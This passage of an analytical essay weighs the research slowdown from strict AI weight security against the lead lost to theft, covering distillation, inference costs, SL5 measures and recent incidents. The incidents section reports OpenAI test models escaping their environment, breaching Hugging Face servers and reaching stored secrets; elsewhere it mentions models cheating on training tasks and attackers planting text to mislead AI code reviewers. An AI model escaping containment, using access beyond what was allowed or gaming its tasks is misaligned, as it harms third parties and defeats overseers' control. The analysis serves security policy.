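Amodei also hopes that companies will copy good practices without a law requiring them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. This may work less well for strict security, because slow approvals and locked-down computers would attract few researchers.

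A domestic rule does not reduce the lead lost to China. In the example, A and B each lose 1.2 months a year to a Chinese competitor that doesn't slow down, even if no one ever tries to steal their weights. A nine-month lead would be gone in seven and a half years, or in about two and a half if the slowdown were 30%. An agreement that also bound China would reduce this loss, and American laboratories might then need less protection. Under Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, developers all subject to a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

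## The case that guarding weights misses most of what leaks

Some people argue that a rival can get most of a leader's advantage without taking its weights, by training on the public model's answers (distillation), hiring the leader's staff, or working out for itself a method that the leader has shown to work. They therefore dispute a point on which supporters and critics of strict security mostly agree, that a leader would lose a great deal if a rival state took its weights. If they are right, strict weight security saves little lead, even if it hardly slows research.

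A theft can take only the lead that remains. Suppose these other routes keep a rival three months behind, when it would otherwise be 12 months behind. Stealing the weights then gains the rival three months instead of 12. If the chance of theft is one in two, the expected loss is 1.5 months, the same as from a 10% research slowdown lasting 15 months. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but has much less reason to if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind.

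### A stolen model and a stolen method

The first support for this view comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who contrast stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, with stolen insights, which give a "generative advantage" because they can improve every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A rival who stole this technique before anyone published it would not have gained a model to run immediately, but could have made every later model more useful.

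Their figures allow a rough conversion into months. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Developers also increased the computing power used to train their best models about fivefold a year. Together, these gains increased effective computing power about fifteenfold a year. A rival with as many chips as the leader but methods that are a year out of date gets about a third as much from each training run. At fifteenfold growth a year, it needs about five months to make up the difference.

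If the rival steals the weights, the five-month lead disappears until the leader finishes its next model. If it steals the methods, it has to train a model before it gains anything, but it then stays level for as long as its own researchers keep pace. If it instead learns each of the leader's new methods a year late, it would be a year behind again after 12 months. Some insights lose their value much sooner, because other laboratories discover them independently within weeks.

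Chips limit what a thief gains from methods too. If the rival has year-old methods and only a tenth of the leader's chips, it is about 15 months behind by the same arithmetic. Stealing everything the leader knows cuts the gap to about ten months, because the leader still has ten times as many chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as a sign that good methods can offset a shortage of hardware. Its models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

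This comparison shows that insights can be worth more than any single model, but not that a laboratory can guard its weights less well. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a foundation for protecting insights and add further measures. They also think that if a company judges that spies are more likely to go after its weights, it could reasonably protect the weights against states and its insights only against ordinary professional hackers.

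Insights would also be harder to guard. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but researchers need to discuss methods to do their work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest measures to hurt productivity more for insights than for weights. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, since an employee can memorise one and pass it on in a sentence or two. But Brundage disagrees with the third view and concludes that a laboratory that can protect only its weights should still do so. Methods are useful only when someone uses them on chips to make better weights or to get more out of existing ones, so it still matters who has the best weights.

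That advice works only if a rival with the methods still can't produce comparable weights soon. A rival short of chips may need many months, which guarding the weights preserves, but one with plenty of chips may need only the length of a training run.

### When running a model costs more than training it

The second support comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Developers used to improve their models mainly through larger training runs, but they can also let a finished model do more computation on each question, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Computation by a finished model is called inference. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, so the more a model depends on inference, the smaller the share of the total cost the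 thief saves.

Ord approximates the computing power that a model uses over its lifetime as

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of questions the model answers and *I* the number of tokens it generates for each. The middle term covers further training after the first long run. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the proportions it gives are rough.

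For a model of about GPT-4's size, Ord assumes a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Training then takes 10<sup>25</sup> units of computation and each answer takes 10<sup>15</sup>, so ten billion answers use as much computation as training. The table leaves out the middle term and shows how much of the total a thief would save by stealing the weights instead of training the same model. The last column assumes a hundred times as much inference per answer, the increase Ord considers.

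| Questions the thief wants answered | Saving at 1,000 tokens per answer | Saving at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 9% | 0.1% |

A thief who wants to serve a stolen model to the public therefore saves almost nothing once inference has grown a hundredfold. Banerjee similarly concludes that a state like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. The training cost that a thief avoids also falls over time, by about a factor of four a year for a model of fixed ability, according to Ord. At that rate, the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two.

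The first row of the table is the exception, because a thief with a few very hard questions still saves nearly everything. Ord added this case to a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), with the example of someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. He also softened the main claim, writing that growth in inference only "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights.

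A larger difficulty with applying Ord's argument to lead is that he assumes training has levelled off, so a rival could train an equally good model and theft only saves it the cost of training. A rival that is behind can't do that yet. Its alternative to theft is to use its own weaker model with more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training, so a model with a tenth of the leader's training would need about 27 times as much inference to match it. The leader's model probably has about three times as many weights, which makes each of its tokens about three times as expensive. Even so, the rival's own model would cost about eight times as much per answer as the stolen one. Theft therefore also reduces this rival's running costs, which are the larger part of its total costs.

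A thief that saves 9% of the computing bill also skips the months that the training run would have taken, and perhaps the months of research before it. The percentage saved therefore does not measure how much of the lead is lost.

Spending figures also cast doubt on whether running models is always the larger expense. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models. The estimate rests on press reports and late-year projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The imbalance was greater in the accounts that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. MiniMax spent $142 million against $38 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million against $9 million in the first half. Research spending includes failed experiments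 and many models, so Ord could still be right about the lifetime of one popular model. But if a rival would otherwise have to repeat even part of that research, theft would save it much more than Ord's formula suggests.

Companies can also use inference to make the next model. Ord's example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing 29 million games against itself. During training it searched through thousands of possible positions before each move, and DeepMind repeatedly trained its network to predict what the search would find. By the end, the network played at about the level of a human professional with no search at all. A thief who copied it would have got the benefit of all that searching without having to do it. If language models improve in the same way, more of a company's spending on inference goes into improving the weights, and stealing them becomes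 more valuable. Ord isn't sure that the method will work for language models.

### Models that outsiders can't query

The strongest reply to the third view is that it fits released models much better than unreleased ones. Distillation requires answers from the model, and a rival can't get those if the leader uses the model only in-house. A fast follower, a developer that stays close behind by reproducing what the leader has shown to work, also depends on the leader showing its results. DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model a few months after OpenAI demonstrated a similar approach with o1. Until a company shows such a result, its rivals may not know which of many ideas to use their chips on.

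The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that theft of internal models is the real danger to American interests, because they are American companies' most advanced models. A thief could use such a model to speed up research or generate training data, or distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips, with no company watching for suspicious queries or cutting off the account. Distillation also partly answers Ord, since a model with a tenth as many weights costs about a tenth as much to run per token, though it is usually less capable.

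The time a thief gains by stealing weights then depends on how long the leader keeps its best model to itself. Suppose followers match every public model three months after its release. If the leader releases a model as soon as it is ready, a thief who takes the weights that day gains three months. If the leader first uses the model in house for five months, the same theft gains eight months. Anthropic's pause on general releases therefore makes its weights more worth stealing, unless its rivals can find another way to learn how it built the new models.

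Brundage thinks people overstate what distillation can do, even for released models. Even if DeepSeek trained R1 partly on o1's answers, which Brundage had not seen anyone prove, R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests. Brundage expects some weights will always be worth protecting very well, because they cost billions of dollars to produce or were trained on sensitive data.

Banerjee, who doubts that most stolen weights are worth much, makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up its owner's AI research, say fivefold. Banerjee also thinks such a model might expose its makers' methods. Weights normally reveal the architecture and little else about how a company built a model. But if the company trained the model on internal documents, or lets the model keep learning as it works, a thief might get the company's secrets by asking the model for them. A reader of Banerjee's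 post doubted that today's training data contains such secrets. And if researchers only show the model the documents while it works, the information stays on the company's servers and isn't stored in the weights.

Unreleased models should be easier to protect, too. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A company could therefore apply its strictest security to unreleased models, and relax it once outsiders can query a model and rivals have begun to catch up. The company would still have to protect an unreleased model while its own researchers used it every day.

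### How to tell which side is right

A small gap between public models is weak evidence for the third view. Rivals might be close behind because they distil, staff talk, they do good research or they have already stolen weights. Weight security would help only against theft.

Knowing whether rivals start to catch up before or after a release would tell us more. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and doesn't release it until July. If a rival matches it in May without stealing the weights, the rival didn't need the public model, and guarding the weights alone wouldn't have preserved the lead for long. This would favour the third view. If rivals always catch up three months after release, however long the leader waits, they are probably learning from the public model. The leader can then keep its lead by holding models back, but only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

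The third view is stronger if distilled models do as well as the originals on long, unfamiliar tasks, including AI research. If they match the originals only on familiar tests and fall behind on real work, the view is weaker, because a thief who took the weights would get abilities that distilled models lack.

The value of guarding weights also depends on how quickly rivals can turn leaked methods into equally good models. If they can do it within a few months, strict weight security preserves at most those few months of lead. If they know the methods but still fall further behind for lack of chips, a stolen model would give them something they couldn't soon make themselves, so the weights are worth guarding even though the methods have leaked.

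## How much strict security slows research

Aschenbrenner thought a 10% slowdown was worth accepting for security, while jbash expected full protection against states to shut a laboratory down. Neither had a measurement to support this, and no AI laboratory seems to have published one yet. Anthropic has come closest. It wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026 that it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run workloads in them "to test what productivity cost they'll incur", but it didn't publish a figure.

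Anyone who wants a number therefore has to estimate it from how the measures would affect people's work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes those measures in more detail than RAND did. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort involving security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

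### From lost working time to lost months

If security rules make researchers 10% less productive, research probably slows by less than 10%, because progress also depends on chips, and most of the rules leave the chips running. The rough formula fitted earlier to AI Lab Watch's estimate (labour to the power 0.48, times computing power to the power 0.52) gives these results when only the researchers lose output:

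| Researchers' output lost | Research slows by | Lead lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 10% | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 28% | 3.4 months |

Research would thus slow by Aschenbrenner's 10% if every researcher lost one working day a week. If security rules also left a fifth of the chips idle, research would slow by 20% in total.

### Measures that researchers would hardly notice

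Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 around 1,000 employees of a leading American company could interact with model weights in their daily research. Most of them probably needed only to ask the model questions, test it or start a training job, which software can let them do without giving them the weights. If a company replaces direct access with such tools, spies have far fewer people to recruit, and researchers lose a little time when they want something the tools can't do.

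Two-person approval also takes little time if it applies only to rare operations. Thiergart and colleagues want it for sensitive commands involving the weights or the keys that encrypt them, and they want at least one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian. Someone who waits an hour a month for a second signature loses well under 1% of their working time. Requiring two-person approval for every training job would be much more burdensome.

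A company can also block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and make its internal services verify each other's identity. Anthropic did both in a company-wide security push that began in April 2026, and cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. These controls add little burden once they are running, but introducing them took a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the push took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

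So even the easier measures occupied part of a leading laboratory for two or three months. Anthropic hasn't said how much research it lost, and it might struggle to work that out because any dip in research that spring had at least two causes. That April, it also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for about a month, mainly to repair tasks that the model could cheat on.

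### Measures that are expensive to build but light to work under

Computers give off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy can pick up and decode. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want shielded buildings and, for the machines that hold the most sensitive models, shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Shielding is expensive and hard to add later, but researchers' programs run the same inside it.

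The draft calls for AI chips that prevent the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt data sent between chips and block unapproved code. Today's chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of the protection, and Nvidia's security model doesn't cover physical attacks. Manufacturers have to design such features in before production, so a laboratory that wants them has to ask years ahead. Once in place, the features run in the background, though the encryption may use some computing power.

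Supply-chain checks are mainly work for the people who buy equipment, who keep records of suppliers, look for counterfeit parts and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The checks affect researchers only if they delay deliveries, but those delays could slow research considerably. If a laboratory's computing power grows fivefold a year, as the computing power used in the largest training runs did up to 2023, getting every chip a month late leaves it with about 13% less computing power at any given time. By the formula above, that alone would slow research by about 7%.

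A limit on how fast data can leave the data centre also needs special hardware, and its effect on research depends on who is doing the research. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", sealed sections of an isolated network, and physically cap the rate at which data leaves them, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to get the file out. For the two-terabyte file in Dean's forecast, a cap of about 63 kilobytes a second would hold a thief up for a year. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 16,000 tokens of uncompressed text a second. A thousand people reading the model's answers without a break would use only about a third of that.

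Automated researchers would reach the cap much sooner. If each wrote 50 tokens a second and sent everything out of the enclave, about 320 of them would be enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that laboratories send out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or summarising results inside the enclave. A larger model also allows a higher cap, because its file takes longer to steal. But a laboratory that wanted to run many thousands of automated researchers would have to design its whole research system around this limit.

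### Measures that slow people every day

Full isolation changes far more of the working day. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connection, so a researcher using it couldn't open a website, install a newly published software package or use another company's coding assistant. Outside data would first go to a separate staging area, where software would screen it for material planted to corrupt a model and people would then check anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker, so these checks would delay access to data while providing uncertain protection.

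The rules are even stricter inside the enclaves, where staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs. Nobody may program interactively, by changing a line, looking at the result and changing it again. This would be hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights.

Researchers lose a larger share of their time when their experiments are short. Suppose testing and signing add two hours to each experiment. A day-long experiment then takes 26 hours, and a researcher who does one after another completes 8% fewer. A one-hour experiment takes three hours, so the researcher completes only a third as many. Working on several at once recovers some of the lost time, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

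Thiergart and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping most research out of the enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI models may try out code that hasn't passed full human review, on confined machines that don't hold the weights. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on one-hour experiments in an enclave, the two-hour wait lowers their output by about a sixth and slows research by about 8%. If they spend half their time on these experiments, their output halves.

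Working conditions would also be unpleasant. Every machine that can reach protected information has to be in a "Red Zone", a hardened and generally windowless area where phones, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden, so working from home would be impossible. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort. That clearance is meant for the custodians of the weights. Taken literally, the rule means ordinary researchers would need either a custodian's clearance or a custodian beside them all day. If one custodian could escort five people, a laboratory with 500 researchers without that clearance would need 100 custodians for escort duty alone. A workable version would probably have to let more people in unescorted.

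Vetting mostly delays new staff. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People in the most sensitive jobs would also face interviews and have to report foreign contacts and travel plans. If a laboratory doubles its staff every year and new people wait three months to start useful work, it always has about 16% fewer people working than it otherwise would, which slows research by about 8%. Their draft allows provisional access during vetting, under extra controls, so the real loss should be smaller.

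In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) warned that American clearances are too slow for AI companies and that government-style compartmentalization would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft addresses some of these problems by allowing shielded offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to distant data centres by encrypted links, and by leaving room for fairly free experimentation outside the enclaves. Designing security with researchers in mind can evidently reduce some of the slowdown, which is a reason to doubt that jbash's near-total halt is inevitable.

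### When security leaves chips idle

The largest slowdown could come from requiring each enclave to fit inside one facility and banning network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the data cap has to travel between them on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model across several sites normally exchanges updates over fast links throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible, and they offer only a speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange updates once a day on disks carried between them.

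A company with half its chips at a second site might then have to train its largest model on the other half. The chips at the second site could still run smaller experiments or answer staff's questions. This limit on training might hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Dean expected American data centres to be much more spread out than those of a centralised Chinese project, and partly for that reason forecast that China would reach SL5 a few months earlier. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough. If the links could be, the limit would mostly disappear.

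False alarms also waste computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring tools built for ordinary offices may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. If alarms stop a training cluster for one day a month, the cluster loses about 3% of its computing time. Laboratories also save regular checkpoints during long training runs so they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so the laboratory has to protect it without slowing recovery.

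### Target dates and workshop polls

The March 2026 draft covers only part of what SL5 needs, mainly items that a laboratory must plan years ahead because it can't add them quickly once the need becomes urgent, such as buildings, chips and a vetting organisation. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues repeatedly mention the need to maintain the speed of innovation and invite evidence that might change the requirements, but they don't estimate how much their measures would slow research.

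The dates may be too late. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, also says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 will likely not be ready before AI research is automated unless something changes.

Dean's forecast includes anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents largely agreed that AI companies would need government help to implement SL5, and there was "some consensus" that it would take top-priority government help and more than six months. The polls are only a rough guide, because Dean's commentary doesn't give the number of respondents and people who attend such workshops may take the threat more seriously than most. Dean's own scenario allows about 12 months to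 get from SL3 to SL5 with a top-priority government effort.

These answers are about how long it takes to build SL5, not how much slower researchers work afterwards. A laboratory might spend two years and billions of dollars on shielded buildings while its researchers kept working in the old ones. The project would then reduce the laboratory's lead only by taking money, engineers or chips away from research.

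### Anthropic's delay

In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It also postponed its mock secure research environment from May to September so that the people involved could work on more ordinary improvements first. By October it had built this prototype and begun to put some of the controls into production. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", though the prototype work concentrated on computer systems and left out matching physical security. This progress is encouraging, but running a finished model is easier to isolate than research, so it doesn't yet show that Anthropic's researchers could work behind an air gap.

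The six-week delay to pretraining followed in November. Amodei called it "very substantial", but in the AI Futures Project's model, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days.

Both can be right, because the delay applied only to pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. The researchers could keep testing new methods, and the chips meant for the training run could do other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training them anyway. There is no evidence for that, but it illustrates why the start date of pretraining is little guide to how the chips were used.

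A run that starts later can also use better methods. If methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, six more weeks of research have the same effect as about 13% more computing power. Newly delivered chips may add more. So the January model should be better than the November one would have been, and Anthropic's research needn't fall six weeks behind even though the model arrives late.

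Research does lose the new model's help during those six weeks. If the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than it is with existing models, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of six weeks, or about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project may have reached its figure another way, but this example shows how a long delay to one model can have such a small effect on overall progress. If the new model would instead double the speed of research, the same delay would lose six weeks of progress at the old speed.

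Customers have to wait the full six weeks for the new model, so Amodei's description fits the commercial race. The two to three days are probably a better measure of how much the lead over China in AI research ability shrinks.

Lifland also modelled a waiting period, under which a company may not use each new frontier model for AI research until some time after finishing it. Anthropic is trying 14 days. If it kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, but in them a two-week wait for every model sets progress back by weeks, while a single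 six-week delay sets it back by days. The repeated wait has the larger effect because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next.

Strict security could slow research once or repeatedly. Moving a laboratory to a new network interrupts work once, but a rule that adds two weeks of security checks before staff can use each new model would cause a repeated delay, like the waiting period. A company deciding which measures to accept should therefore worry less about a pause to install them than about small delays that recur with every model.

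Anthropic's staffing change could also matter more than the late start. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance AI capabilities. If those teams had 1,000 people, losing a tenth of them would slow research by about 5%, or 18 days over a year. But much of their new work is alignment, so security would account for only part of that delay.

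### Preparing SL5 now and switching it on later

If the lasting slowdown is the main problem, a laboratory could build all the security measures in advance and wait to apply the strictest rules until its models are valuable enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress in 2025, Nevo proposes a government-led effort of two to three years based on this principle, and argues that having the option to apply those rules "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress".

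The sprint would begin with research by the US defence research agency DARPA into tools that automatically rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that it behaves correctly. Other agencies would help chipmakers add protection against tampering. The Defense or Energy Department would then support small pilot sites that can run models but not pretrain them. A company that discovered a finished model was critical to national security could move it to one of these sites in an emergency. After the pilots, the government would build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars, own them, and run them with private partners, much like America's national laboratories.

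In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) again recommends a prototype at SL4 or SL5 for sensitive government work. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger site that runs models. These sums are small for a leading AI company or a government. But researchers couldn't train new models at a site built to run finished ones, and full-scale sites cost tens of billions of dollars.

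Waiting to adopt strict security could reduce the research time lost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict security slows research by 10% and that a laboratory expects to need it for one year, starting two years from now. If the laboratory adopts the rules today, it loses 3.6 months over the three years. If it prepares first, it can work normally for a year and a half and then spend six months switching over. If research runs 20% slower during the switch, the laboratory loses 1.2 months then and another 1.2 months during the year under strict rules. Waiting therefore saves 1.2 months, a third of the loss, provided that the preparation itself doesn't slow research.

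That condition is doubtful. The security engineers who design an isolated network often also keep the current one running, and researchers have to help rebuild their tools for the new one. The switch would also come when AI is speeding up research and each lost month sets a laboratory back further. Until the switch, the laboratory's weights would have weaker protection, and moving a model to a safe site would not recover copies already stolen. Anthropic's approach of introducing controls as they become ready is slower at first, but it lets researchers find out which rules get in their way before they have to work under all of them at once.

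Preparing is still better than having no option, since nobody can build a shielded data centre in six months. The government could also reduce the competitive loss by giving every company the same target. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a voluntary guide to AI data-centre security. The legal analysis *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST security publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

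### Letting AI do the security work

AI could shorten the preparation and lighten the rules, and in some settings it already searches for weaknesses faster than people do. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders it had paid to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. Filters are a different target from a network that holds weights, but Anthropic also uses its models to search for ways out of its isolated test environments and to review infrastructure code before it goes live.

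The same skill could remove much of the wait for signed code. If an AI reviewer cut that wait from two hours to five minutes, a one-hour experiment would take 65 minutes instead of three hours. One of the worst burdens would then slow researchers in the enclave by only about 8%, and the laboratory as a whole by much less. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that outsiders may plant text in code or data to mislead an AI that checks it. Attackers also get better AI, and Nevo expects them to adopt it sooner than defenders, who need approvals before they can change important systems.

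In Dean's scenario, reaching SL5 for weights still takes about a year even with AI that is better at cybersecurity than any human, because much of the work involves buildings, staff and the government.

As AI does more of the research itself, the security rules that are hardest on human researchers would slow research less. Automated researchers are unaffected by windowless rooms, don't need three months of background checks and can work on the isolated network from the start. But the cap on outgoing data and the ban on connecting enclaves would slow research more, because they limit how many automated researchers can work together and how many chips can train one model.

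## How likely a theft is and how many months it would give the thief

Strict security saves lead only if it stops a theft that would otherwise have happened, however much it slows research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* drew on over 100 experts, knew of no publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. They noted other break-ins, including one into Microsoft's email, and warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. No confirmed theft seems to have come to light in 2026 either, although intruders broke into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

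### What intruders have reached so far

In early 2023 someone broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, and the New York Times reported the theft the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder apparently didn't get any algorithms or training data.

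Anthropic had at least three lapses in 2026. It left details of its unannounced model Mythos in a public database, then accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, as Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. They used it for about two weeks to run Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's own account. Martindale (2026), in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, blames a chain of breaches in outside suppliers'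 tools.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI admitted (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026). Such secrets are usually passwords and keys that let one program log in to another, so an intruder can use them to get into more systems. The Hacktron researchers who took over two OpenAI accounts that month also reached internal systems.

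None of this amounts to stealing a model. Someone with a stolen key can query a model only until the company cancels the key, but the company cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights. Still, both people and AI agents have got past the outer defences of leading laboratories, and a state intelligence service has far more time and money than the contractors or the startup had.

### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

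A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and a spy who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet and come back for the next model. A company that does notice may say nothing, as OpenAI did in 2023. Even when an incident in July 2026 involved Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026).

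No rule requires AI companies to tell the public when a model escapes its test environment, as the Californian broadcaster KQED pointed out after the Hugging Face attack. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such failures, but other companies may have had them too. Even those two disclose selectively. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents, the office of US congressman Greg Casar complained that the company hadn't fully answered whether it had told anyone about them at the time, or which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A theft of weights would embarrass a company at least as much as an escaped model, so it might also go undisclosed.

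The lack of public reports of a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has already stolen a leading model at 25%. If the public would hear about such a theft 30% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to about 19%. If the public would hear 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 3%. The 30% figure is probably closer to the truth. In January 2025, ten people at an AI security workshop, whose answers Dean used for the AI 2027 security forecast, put the chance that even the US government would learn within a month of a state's theft in 2027 at 47%, and a government that does learn of a theft may not announce it.

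China is unlikely to have stolen the best American model and put it on sale, because its public models would then have caught up immediately, and they still trail by months. But it could have stolen a model and kept it in-house for research or espionage.

### What the defences are meant to stop

According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the protections for the company's most capable models are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

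Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, lists the exclusions: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and any insider who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, the insider exclusion covers many ordinary researchers, whom a foreign intelligence service would naturally try to recruit.

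Anthropic lists ten controls against everyone else. For example, staff can run only approved software on their devices, and stolen credentials don't work from outside approved networks. The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. And as companies make it harder to copy a model through its answers (distillation) or to use it without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A company that suppresses distillation should therefore expect more attempts at theft.

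The thief could also be a company rather than a foreign state. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty. Someone from Anthropic replied that, as far as they knew, the protections did cover theft by partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The post concedes that Amazon or Google would be putting its business and reputation at great risk. That risk seems too great to take for a gain of a few months on one competitor.

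States have fewer such worries, and people in the field treat them as the main threat. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Gekker and colleagues also write that the threat from states "exceed[s] what any single company can address alone". Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, but Anthropic's description of its own defences supports their claim.

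### A forecast that comes due in early 2027

In Dean's April 2025 forecast, a leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, stays about six months ahead of China until early 2027, when China steals its most advanced model. The US government finds out within a month and steps in to help. OpenBrain then takes about 12 months of top-priority effort, until the end of 2027, to get from SL3 to SL5.

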